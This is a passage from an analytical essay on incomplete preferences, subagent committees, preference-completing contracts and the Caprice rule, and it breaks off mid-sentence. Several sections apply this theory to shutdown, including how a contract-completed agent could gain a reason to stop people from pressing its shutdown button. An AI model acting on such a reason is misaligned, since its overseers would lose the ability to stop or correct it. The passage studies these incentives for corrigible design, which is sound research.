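A market's wealth distribution is hidden only in the sense that the market can't choose it. When a reader objected that the line between internal and external was arbitrary, Wentworth replied that people can observe much of the distribution, but the market can't trade one distribution for another. Carol would veto a transfer of her money to Dan, and Dan would veto the reverse. The traders therefore behave like a committee even though they never vote. If somebody offers the market $5,000 for five Apple shares, the traders can supply the shares and divide the money in many ways. The market will accept if at least one of those ways leaves no trader worse off.

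### Whether economics shows that markets have no utility function

Economists use the term "representative agent" for an imaginary person whose choices stand in for those of a whole population. Wentworth wrote as though economists had established that such an agent does not exist in general. A commenter who had searched the literature with a colleague disagreed. They had found one proof that a market's utility function could not take a certain restricted form, but neither their search nor a bounty had turned up a proof that markets generally have no utility function. The commenter thought Wentworth's version was new and fairly easy to show informally.

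Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, take a family of utility functions that differ in some parameter, such as risk aversion, and ask whether one member of the family can represent a varied population. They prove that when people receive separate allocations, this is possible only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive and the parameter merely adds a constant. Most utility functions that economists use do not meet these conditions.

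To see why, suppose two people share a reward and each has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a standard measure of their caution stays the same however large the reward. The measure is 0.25 for one person and 0.75 for the other. If we give their utilities equal weight, the pair's relative risk aversion is 0.5 for a reward of 1 but 0.35 for a reward of 16, so it isn't constant. The pair can still maximise a utility function, because the average of their utilities is one. The theorem excludes only a representative from the same family, not every possible utility function.

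Jackson and Yariv also describe older results that come closer to Wentworth's claim. William Gorman showed in the 1950s that total demand depends on total income alone only under a strong restriction, that everyone divides each extra dollar among goods in the same way. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference even when each individual's demand is well-behaved. Carol and Dan together violate this axiom when each basket is chosen over the other. Their example is enough to show that some markets have no utility function over total goods, so Wentworth is right if "in general" means "not always". But if Carol and Dan spent their money in the same proportions, its distribution would make no difference and one utility function would describe them both.

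### Committees under uncertainty

Wentworth considered only options with certain outcomes. He conjectured that under uncertainty, an agent that can't be exploited would be a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers (members that also hold probabilities and update them on evidence). He described the problem as wide open, but economists had already solved a large part of it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of expected utility that dropped the axiom. He represented preferences with a single function that gives a preferred lottery a higher expected utility, but a lottery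 with a higher expected utility is not necessarily preferred. Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences or if the agent satisfies a stronger continuity condition.

A representation that works in both directions needs several functions. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the result for lotteries over finitely many outcomes and credits it to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells, and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. An agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity if and only if there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

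the agent weakly prefers X to Y ⇔ EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every *u* in *U*,

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function *u*. (Like the other axioms, this takes for granted that the agent likes every lottery at least as much as itself.) Dropping completeness from the original theorem thus replaces the single maximiser with a committee of maximisers. Evren compares an agent of this kind to a coalition that makes a change only if it harms no member.

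For the pizza buyer, a coin toss between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom one is worth 0.5 to each member of the committee. A gamble with a 60% chance of both toppings and a 40% chance of plain cheese is worth 0.6 to each, so the committee will exchange the coin toss for the gamble, although it can't rank the two pizzas in the toss. It won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for the gamble, because the pepperoni member's expected utility would drop from 1 to 0.6. Choices between lotteries depend on the relative sizes of each member's utilities, whereas only their order matters when outcomes are certain.

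Uncertainty can also enlarge the committee. Preferences over a finite set of certain outcomes need only finitely many members, but Evren points out that preferences over lotteries with finitely many prizes may need infinitely many. We can picture the changes that an agent would accept as directions in a space of lotteries, where each member rules out all the directions on one side of a flat boundary. Finitely many flat boundaries can enclose a pyramid but not a round cone, and with four or more prizes the acceptable changes can form a round cone. McCarthy and colleagues prove that in spaces of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy independence and a standard continuity condition but still don't match any set of expected utilities.

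Committee members can also disagree about facts. McCarthy and colleagues distinguish work on incomplete tastes from work on incomplete beliefs, where the agent has no single set of probabilities. Some economists have combined the two. The theorem Danan states covers only tastes and takes the probabilities as given.

Wentworth's conjecture goes further than these theorems. He wanted to start from an agent that can't be exploited and let its preferences depend on its history, while the economists start from axioms about preferences between lotteries. One of those axioms is independence. Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness, so anyone who wants to derive an expected-utility committee from the absence of exploitation will have to defend independence another way.

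### How much the unanimity rule contributes

One reader, after working through more examples, suspected that the requirement of unanimous agreement was doing all the work and the subagents none. Majority voting shows why the rule matters. Suppose a committee has three members with these rankings, best first:

- pepperoni, mushroom, olives;
- mushroom, olives, pepperoni;
- olives, pepperoni, mushroom.

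Two of the three members will vote to trade mushroom for pepperoni, two to trade pepperoni for olives, and two to trade olives for mushroom. The committee can therefore end up back where it started, and somebody can charge it a small fee at every step, even though each member has an ordinary utility function. This can't happen under unanimity. A full circle returns every member to its original utility, so any member that gained from one step must have lost from another, which it would have vetoed.

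Wentworth agreed that most of the predictive power comes from how the subagents interact. Utility functions combined under looser rules can describe almost any behaviour. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), for example, includes a representation for preferences that satisfy independence but need not be transitive or continuous, similar to earlier work that used coalitions of utility functions. Saying that a machine consists of subagents therefore predicts very little about its behaviour unless we add that each subagent has a veto.

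The veto also leaves some choices open. Another reader asked which pizza the buyer would take if it had neither and had to choose between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't settle this and that it depends on the system's internal structure. The system therefore needs a further rule. Danan studies a two-stage procedure for societies, which relies on unanimity where it gives an answer and falls back on a decisive rule where it doesn't. One such rule maximises the lowest utility. If X would give two members 1 and 3, and Y would give them 3 and 2, the members disagree and the rule selects Y. However, the fallback rule can violate independence. In a machine with a shutdown button, the fallback rule could matter more than the members' utilities, because a running machine that kept the status quo whenever its members disagreed would go on running.

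### How many members a rich history needs

Splitting states can produce a very large graph. A reader described a pizza eater who starts with no preference between toppings, stops liking each one after getting it, and then prefers any topping not yet tried. Wentworth replied that a committee could represent this, and estimated that *n* toppings would need *n* × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, one for each combination of a current topping and a set of other toppings already tried. Ten toppings would need 5,120 states. He did not know how many members the committee would need, and thought it better to describe this eater as a single agent learning what it likes.

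The number of members can be much smaller than the number of states. Two members are enough to represent a person who cares about lives and beauty, even though that person might be unable to rank thousands of outcomes against one another. But the three-topping example belongs to a series in which 2*n* options need *n* members. For one standard kind of random ordering, a commenter found that the number of members grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of states. A world of a million on-off switches has 2 to the power of a million states, so it would need on the order of a thousand members. The commenter thought such numbers were too large for a plausible model of a person. Another reader replied that real preferences are far from random and tend to follow a few broad concerns, which would greatly reduce the number. Nobody in the exchange measured the order dimension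 of a real agent's preferences.

A more serious difficulty is that splitting states weakens the ban on cycles. Wentworth told one reader that an agent that notices it is going in circles and stops has no true cycle, because its memory has changed. But a machine that kept a complete log of its trades would never be in the same full state twice, so its graph could not contain a cycle even if it paid a fee on every trade and went bankrupt. The absence of cycles is therefore evidence of good sense only if we limit which facts about the past count as part of the state.

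### Description or inner parts

The traveller's two members show how artificial a committee can be. The first always assigns a higher utility to having come from Philadelphia, and the second to having come from Washington. These preferences never lead to a choice. They only block moves that the traveller could not make anyway, so we have no reason to look for either member in the traveller's brain.

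Similar preferences can also suggest different accounts of an agent's inner workings. Under a different continuity condition, Evren obtains a set of utility functions, each matching a way the agent might choose, at least when it can also choose any mixture of the lotteries on offer. Evren likens this to an agent with several selves, any of which could have made the choice, rather than a coalition whose members must all agree. An agent without separate parts could also have gaps in its preferences because it has missing information or limited computing power.

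A reader of *Why Subagents?* worried that the argument proved too little about minds, since people who say that a mind has subagents usually mean more than that its preferences are incomplete. Wentworth accepted the distinction between behaviour and architecture, but conjectured that the two would tend to go together in anything that evolves. If a system is built from subagents with vetoes, it will still avoid waste when those subagents vary. He argued that a small change to most other designs would be likely to introduce waste, so evolution would find good designs more easily among committees. This is plausible, but he offered no experiment or simulation to support it, so we can't assume that a machine whose behaviour fits a committee will also do what a group of negotiators would do. Wentworth's later claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members would strike bargains therefore needs an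 argument that applies to the machine itself.

Because human choices look highly path-dependent, Wentworth proposed that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers that constantly negotiate with one another. He bet that a future AI able to scan a whole brain and calculate the preferences in it would find several optimisers rather than one, though he thought neither picture was complete. Readers who liked the idea doubted that the mind needs literal unanimity. One suggested that only some subagents are strong enough to block a given decision, and that the process looks unanimous if we ignore the rest. Wentworth thought vetoes fitted the way people respond when asked to trade one sacred value for another. The proposal is a promising hypothesis about some human choices, but the mathematics can't confirm it, because the same mathematics would fit those choices whether or not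 the brain contained separate optimisers.

The committee picture also suggests a design for a machine that accepts shutdown. One reader asked whether it would be enough for a single member to veto every plan that stops people from pressing the off switch. Wentworth replied that this member would itself be a utility maximiser, so someone would still have to write a utility function that favours not interfering with the switch. Soares and colleagues had found that hard to do for a whole agent. A veto would prevent the other members from outweighing this one, however much they stood to gain, but it would block only the plans that this member's utility function correctly scored as interference.

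## The view that committees contract into a single agent

When every member of a committee has a veto, no trade can leave any of them worse off, but the vetoes can block a pair of trades that together would leave everyone better off. Nate Soares, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, recounts a conversation in which he put this point to Wentworth. Suppose Alice and Bob make up a market that receives two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and the second would take two mushrooms from Bob and give Alice three peppers. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing, so Alice could have given Bob one pepper and both would have been better off.

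Committee members can gain from a contract even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob can't trade with each other, and they know they will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that costs them a dollar, neither gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

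Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making deals with each other over the body's energy supply. Soares agreed that many existing systems miss the gains from such deals, but he expected highly capable ones to take them. Wentworth came to agree. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell withdrew his earlier claim that there is nothing wrong with incomplete preferences. They argued that an agent with such preferences has a reason to complete them by contract. A contract here is a binding agreement among committee members, or a precommitment by a single agent, that settles in advance how to resolve preferential gaps.

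### The pizza contract

John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows:

| Utility to | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They receive a few offers to trade their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

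John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would give up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David would give up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both of them gain from this depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they sign before they know whether they will start with mushroom pizza (probability 0.25) or anchovy pizza (probability 0.75). They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. The table gives the probability of each final pizza and the two expected utilities.

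| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Always trade | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Always trade mushroom, trade anchovy one time in three | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would refuse to sign a contract under which they always trade, because he would give up anchovy three times as often as John would give up mushroom, lowering his expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the pair draw lots as soon as they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his only if the draw goes against him, which has a one in three chance. They then get anchovy as often as before, but a probability of 0.25 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each one's expected utility by 0.25.

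One reader pointed out that a contract like this can still miss gains. If the pair started with mushroom and got both offers in turn, they would reach pepperoni only one time in three. Wentworth answered that the contract only has to leave the pair better off than keeping their vetoes would, even if it isn't the best one available.

### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. For John and David, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fit the same pattern, so an agent with a preferential gap has strongly incomplete preferences.

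Their argument has two halves. The first half generalises the pizza contract. Suppose the agent adds a preference for C over A with probability *p*, and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes the agent end up with C more often, and raising *q* makes it end up with C less often. Now set both to 1 and compare the frequency of C with what it was originally:

- If C has become less frequent, keep *p* at 1 and lower *q*. When *q* reaches 0, C is more frequent than it was originally, so at some value in between its frequency is unchanged.
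- If C has become more frequent, keep *q* at 1 and lower *p* until the frequency of C is back to its original value.

Either way, the only overall effect is to move some probability from A to B, which the agent prefers. In the pizza example, setting *p* and *q* to 1 cut the frequency of anchovy from 0.75 to 0.25, so *p* stayed at 1 and *q* came down to one third.

This is only an outline of a proof. An agent that has B instead of A may also make different trades later. Wentworth and Lorell expect these later effects to be good for every member, provided that each option's value includes what the agent could get for it in future, but they don't prove this.

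The second half shows that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. Suppose an agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z. If it preferred X to Z, it would rank those two options while having no preference between Y and either of them, which is strong incompleteness. So it has no preference between X and Z either. We can therefore sort the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups. If the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it must prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second, because any exception would create a preference inside one of the groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

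The pizza contract leads to such a function however the draw turns out. If David loses his veto, the pair ranks all five pizzas. If he keeps it, they prefer both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between the first two, so the function can give those two the same number.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since an agent with them can always gain by signing a further contract. This would matter for shutdown. An agent might prefer a long run earning $2 to a long run earning $1, and have no preference between either of these and a short run. It could commit to a random draw that sometimes makes it give up the $1 run for the short run, and sometimes the short run for the $2 run. It would run for a short time as often as before, and would earn $2 more often. But whenever the draw gave it a preference for the $2 run over the short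 one, it would have a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button.

### The merged utility function

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a group's utility function must look like if it has one. Suppose that every member of a group satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group does too, and that the group likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every member does. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights:

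U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ

Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences are complete. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the members' own interests give them a reason to make those preferences complete. A corollary in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) applies the formula to a machine that acts for two people with the same beliefs. A policy for the machine is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. The corollary is that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

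The pizza contract meets this condition. If David has a weight of two thirds and John has one third, mushroom is worth 4/3 to the pair, and anchovy and pepperoni are worth 7/3 each. The pair always gives up mushroom for anchovy and is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so trading between those two one time in three is as good as any other choice.

But the tie holds only at one exact weighting. If David's weight is slightly higher, the pair always keeps anchovy, and John's expected utility drops to 1, which is less than he gets by keeping his veto. If David's weight is slightly lower, the pair always takes pepperoni, and David is worse off than with his veto. Both gain only if the weights produce the tie and the pair breaks it at random. Under the merged utility function, the pair has no reason to break the tie at random, so the members depend on the original contract for their shares.

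The utilities don't determine what those shares should be either. If David's chance of losing his veto is anywhere between one in six and two in three, both he and John do better than with no contract. David wants the chance to be near the bottom of that range, and John wants it near the top. Comparing their gains won't help, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. Soares accepted that the members also need some shared idea of what is fair. One candidate, which doesn't depend on the scales, gives each of them a utility halfway between those of their best and worst acceptable deals. For this pizza, David would lose his veto with a probability of 5/12, giving him a utility of 2.6875 and John a utility of 1.625.

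A group that cares about fairness may not fit Harsanyi's formula. Suppose two people both want something that only one can have, and they would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either of them outright. An expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a gamble between two outcomes to both outcomes, so this group violates the independence axiom. When a reader asked whether the argument needs independence as well as completeness, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into it much. The utility function that he and Lorell construct ranks only outcomes that are certain, so a further argument is needed to show that the merged agent would maximise expected utility when it chooses between gambles.

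### Members who disagree about the facts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members have the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If they don't, there may be no contract that both would sign. Suppose David still thinks that the chance of starting with mushroom is 0.25, but John thinks it is 0.75. John now expects that he will often give up mushroom for anchovy and seldom get pepperoni in return. He will sign only if David's chance of losing his veto is at least one and a half times his own. David will sign only if his chance is at most two thirds of John's, so no draw satisfies both.

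A merger with fixed weights can even leave both John and David expecting to lose. With equal weights, mushroom is worth 1.5 to the pair, anchovy 2 and pepperoni 2.5, so the merged agent would accept either offer. Given his own beliefs, each expects to lose 0.25 from this policy.

*Servant of Many Masters* gives a more general rule for merging when people have different beliefs. Each person's weight must change as the machine makes observations, staying proportional to their initial weight multiplied by the probability they had assigned to what the machine has observed so far. The person whose predictions were better therefore gets more say. Each can be happy with this in advance, because each expects to be the better predictor.

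Suppose John and David merge under this rule with equal initial weights. If mushroom arrives, John's weight becomes three times David's, because John gave mushroom three times the probability that David did. The merged agent then values mushroom at 1.75 and anchovy at 1.5, so it keeps the mushroom pizza. If anchovy arrives, David's weight becomes three times John's, and the merged agent keeps the anchovy pizza. In both cases it does what the committee with vetoes would have done. Members who disagree about the facts can therefore have a Pareto-optimal arrangement that still looks path-dependent from the outside.

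Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the contract work when beliefs differ. For instance, John could bet David that mushroom will arrive, since both would expect to win. Such bets would bring gains that members who agree can't get, but the result need not be an agent with one fixed utility function over pizzas.

### When every part gains by merging

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, take a different approach to the question of when agents benefit from merging. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, where a higher probability means that it favours the outcome more. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They chose this measure because training pushes language models to assign a high log-probability to the text they see. To merge several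 agents, raise each one's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight β, multiply the results together, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the utilities, as in Harsanyi's formula, and converting it back into probabilities. A member gains from the merger if its expected utility is higher under the merged probabilities than under its own.

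With only two possible outcomes, two agents that differ can't both gain from merging. Suppose one assigns 60% to an outcome and the other assigns 90%. The merged probability is between the two, so the outcome they both favour becomes more likely than the first agent had it and less likely than the second did. The first agent therefore gains and the second loses.

With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose David assigns 69.9% to sausage, 30% to anchovy and 0.1% to mushroom, and John does the same with anchovy and mushroom reversed. With equal weights, the merged agent assigns about 95% to sausage and 2.4% to each of the others, because each member almost rules out the other's second choice. Each member's expected utility rises from about −0.62 to −0.53. Averaging their probabilities instead would lower it to about −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit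 one member without harming another. They compare averaging to picking a member at random and letting that member dictate the outcome.

They also prove that some sets of agents can't all gain from merging, whatever positive weights they use. Even if an agent gains by joining a group, a part of that agent may lose. For example, a person might benefit from joining a hard-working team while the part of them that wants to sleep does worse.

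These results are consistent with the pizza contract because the two comparisons use different baselines. Lee and colleagues ask whether a member does better in the merger than it would by getting its own way entirely. John and David only have to do better than they would with both vetoes in place, which is much easier. The results show that gains from merging depend on what the members could get without it. If a committee member could act alone, it might have no reason to sign the contract. Lee and colleagues add that the parts in their model need not correspond to identifiable components of a trained network, so we can't use the theorems to determine whether a given model contains parts that could merge.

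### Irreversible choices and failed bargains

The pizza contract works by letting the pair pass through anchovy on average. A commenter on the post who writes as xuan objected that some choices can't be reversed. Suppose John and David each prefer freedom to prison and prison to death, and neither would die for the other. Consider these outcomes:

- A: John is in prison and David is dead.
- B: John is free and David is dead.
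- C: John is dead and David is alive.

The pair prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either A or B, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. But going from A to B by way of C would require bringing David back to life, and then John.

Another reader replied that irreversibility matters only because it gives some trades no chance of happening. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the contract can fail in such cases. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, giving up a veto on that trade changes nothing, and the pair of subagents is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them incomplete. This leaves a much weaker conclusion, because an indifferent agent has no incentive to complete its preferences.

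Although shutdown looks like an irreversible choice of this kind, since a machine that has shut down can't accept an offer to keep running, a machine can often choose between a short run and a long one before either has happened. One reader similarly suggested replacing "John is dead" with "John will die tomorrow" and making the trades today. The objection therefore protects an agent's preferential gaps only if the agent has no such choices while it is still running.

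In xuan's second example, John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may arrive with room for only one of them. Neither would agree in advance that the boat should take the other. Xuan expects the bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other, so force rather than reason would decide who gets the place. As a reader pointed out, these preferences aren't strongly incomplete. Both rescues are better for the pair than no rescue, and the pair lacks a preference only between the two rescues. Wentworth and Lorell's construction would give the two rescues the same utility, which doesn't settle who gets on the boat.

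The example is more useful as a warning about enforcement. Drawing lots would give each man a 50% chance of survival, which is better than letting the boat leave empty. But the loser of the draw would then have good reason to fight for the place. Alice and Bob have the same problem on a smaller scale. When the offer arrives, the one who stands to lose a dollar would do better to veto it. The members need some way to bind themselves, such as a long series of future dealings that a cheat would lose, or a mechanism that permanently removes the veto.

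Bargains can also fail because members have private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, then in general no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can guarantee that they make every trade that would benefit them both. Each has a reason to misstate their valuation. A reader who cited this theorem added that making a contract uses resources, which might be worth more than the contract gains. Another reader suggested that members might dislike bargaining itself, or the use of random draws.

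Wentworth and Lorell themselves allow that bargaining can break down. They also conclude that if real markets don't act like single maximisers, a third party should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people. If nobody has collected these profits, markets might already be close to having a utility function, or the contracts might cost too much to arrange, and we can't tell which from the argument alone.

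A single machine might avoid many of these difficulties, because its committee members don't have to be negotiators who can lie or break promises. But then something other than a contract between the members has to make the change, such as the machine's own decision to modify itself, a designer, or the training process.

### Who makes the commitment

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell admit that it is odd for John and David to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. When trading, John and David compare each pizza only with the one they have, and never accept a worse pizza to exchange it for a better one later. But they sign the contract entirely for the sake of future trades. Wentworth and Lorell offer two ways to make sense of this combination.

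The first is to make the members far-sighted throughout. They would then value a pizza partly for what they could get in exchange. If many vegetarians were about to offer sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza would be valuable even to someone who disliked mushrooms. Its value would fall as trading time ran out, or if John and David learned there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. The contract would therefore have to be a policy that responds to new information instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell leave this version of the argument for later work.

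The second is to have something other than the agent do the planning. A far-sighted designer could choose a short-sighted agent's preferences, or evolution or a training algorithm could select them. This fits some real systems well, but it changes the conclusion, because the original coherence argument was meant to show that a capable agent would itself notice its losses and become a utility maximiser.

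In his comments on the post, Thornley argues that even a far-sighted designer may gain nothing by completing an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and the designer knows the agent will face one of two equally likely sequences of choices. Both begin with a choice between the egg and the album.

- In the first sequence, an agent that chooses the album can later swap it for the egg plus a dollar. An agent that chooses the egg has followed a dominated strategy.
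- In the second sequence, an agent that chooses the egg can later swap it for the album plus a dollar. An agent that chooses the album has followed a dominated strategy.

If the agent chooses the egg with probability *p*, its chance of following a dominated strategy is

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever the value of *p*. Committing the agent to the egg, or to the album, makes no difference. The designer can improve the odds only if one sequence is more likely than the other. If the first has a probability of 0.6, an agent that always chooses the album has a 0.4 chance of following a dominated strategy. But that agent will also never end up with the egg alone, or with the album plus a dollar, and it isn't clear that the new mixture of outcomes is better than the old one.

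Thornley's example is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's result, because it specifies only how the agent makes the first choice in each sequence. Suppose the agent also picks at random at the second choice. The designer could leave the first choice random but have the agent always take the option with the extra dollar at the second. This moves a probability of 1/8 from the egg to the egg plus a dollar, and another 1/8 from the album to the album plus a dollar. Wentworth and Lorell would count that as a pure gain, and the agent's preferences would no longer be strongly incomplete. Yet its chance of following a dominated strategy would still be 0.5. A designer can therefore have a reason to complete an agent's preferences even when this won't make the agent less likely to follow a dominated strategy, and the case for a contract has to rest on the gain in outcomes.

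Thornley's broader reply is that an agent that can see the offers coming doesn't have to fill any gaps in its preferences, because it can avoid dominated strategies by planning ahead, for example by following what he calls the Caprice rule. An agent that can't see them coming won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. A far-sighted designer could fill the gaps for a short-sighted agent, but a designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown could choose to leave them in. Thornley concedes that training might still make complete preferences hard to avoid.

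## The view that incomplete preferences are stable without subagents

A committee with vetoes can miss a gain because its members veto any trade that would leave them worse off, even when the trade is a step towards something they all prefer. An agent with preferential gaps doesn't have to choose like this. Thornley argues that a single agent can keep its gaps and still avoid every dominated strategy, if it has a suitable rule for choosing when it has no preference. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the economist Sami Petersen developed such a rule and proved several theorems about it.

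### Remembering what the agent turned down

Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. For example, the owner of the egg can keep it or move on to a choice between the album and the egg less a dollar. An owner who moves on has turned down the egg, so the policy rules out the egg less a dollar and the owner takes the album. This doesn't conflict with the owner's preferences, because the owner has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar.

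Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which offers it will get, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

1. The agent saw this choice coming, so it would have taken A if it liked both B and C less than A. It therefore likes at most one of them less than A.
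2. The policy can conflict with a preference only if it excludes one of the two, say B, while the agent prefers B to C.
3. The policy excludes B only if the agent prefers A to B. If the agent also prefers B to C, then by transitivity it prefers A to C.
4. The agent would then like both B and C less than A, which contradicts step 1.

The proof extends to choices with more outcomes. If the policy excludes an option, it also excludes everything the agent likes less than that option, so the agent can follow the policy without ever choosing an option over one it prefers.

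The policy violates decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's principle that only the options still available matter. If an agent with circular preferences violates this principle to avoid losing money, it has to act against one of its preferences. The professor could resolve to refuse all of the dean's offers and keep the original contract for free, but at the last offer, the professor would have to turn down the assistant professorship while preferring it to the contract. Every other way of avoiding the $20 payment also requires acting against a preference. An agent with preferential gaps doesn't have to do this, because its memory of earlier offers matters only when it has no preference between the options in front of it.

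Gustafsson can still hold that a rational agent would ignore the options it has turned down. But we need a further reason to predict that machines will do so. A machine with preferential gaps might lose a dollar by ignoring those options, and remembering them never requires it to act against its preferences.

### The Caprice rule

Thornley's policy depends only on the past, so it doesn't stop an agent from missing a later gain. In the single-sweetening money pump, for example, an agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, which it can then swap for the egg plus a dollar.

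A committee with vetoes keeps the egg, because one member ranks the egg above the album and blocks the first swap. The committee therefore never gets to the second swap and misses the chance to have the egg plus a dollar.

Thornley's Caprice rule deals with this pump as well as the single-souring one. He named it after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. The agent compares whole sequences of trades by their results. It excludes a sequence if another available sequence has a result that is at least as high on each of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It then chooses freely among the sequences that remain. In the single-sweetening pump it has three:

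- **Make no swap.** This leaves the agent with the egg. The rule excludes it, because two swaps would bring the egg plus a dollar.
- **Swap once.** This brings the album, and the rule allows it.
- **Swap twice.** This brings the egg plus a dollar, and the rule allows it too.

A far-sighted agent therefore always makes the first swap and never ends up with the egg alone. After that swap, it may keep the album or swap it for the egg plus a dollar, since it has no preference between them.

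The rule also prevents the loss in the sequence of four offers, where a cautious owner paid a dollar for nothing. The owner can keep the egg for free by refusing every offer, so the rule excludes paying $1 or $2 to keep it. It also excludes taking the album less a dollar, because the album itself was on offer. The owner therefore ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. The reason to pay was the risk of later taking the album less a dollar, which the rule removes.

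Thornley's Caprice rule uses the same utility functions that describe a committee. A committee uses them to judge each trade separately, and it rejects any trade that one of the functions ranks as worse than keeping what it has. The Caprice rule uses them to compare final results, and the agent is free to choose when the functions rank those results differently. Petersen traces the dispute with Wentworth and Lorell to this difference. Wentworth and Lorell's agent looks only one step ahead and gives up what it has only for something it prefers. Such an agent can follow a dominated strategy, but this doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences will.

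An agent that follows the Caprice rule can even get the gains from John and David's pizza contract without first changing its preferences. Suppose a single agent has their two utility functions, plans before it knows which pizza it will start with, and can include random draws in its plans. The rule forbids it to refuse both trades, because the contract's policy does better on both functions.

### Incomparable options and Suzumura consistency

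Philosophers had asked how to choose between incomparable options long before anyone wanted to build a machine with preferential gaps. Joseph Raz holds that when two careers are incomparable, reason permits a person to choose either. Ruth Chang has argued that such options may be comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Both views allow either career, but a person who may choose either option each time can still do badly over a series of choices, as in the single-souring pump, which Chang suggested in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as a general problem, in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns well but the series does not.

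Bradley (2015) provides two ideas that help with this problem. The first distinguishes between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choices the agent actually makes. A person with no preference between two careers is permitted to take either, isn't required to take either, and will take one.

The other idea is that preferences which needn't be complete needn't be transitive either. Someone might prefer X to Y and be indifferent between Y and Z, but never have compared X with Z. Transitivity would require this person to prefer X to Z. Bradley asks only for Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Writing ≽ for weak preference and ≻ for strict preference, the condition is:

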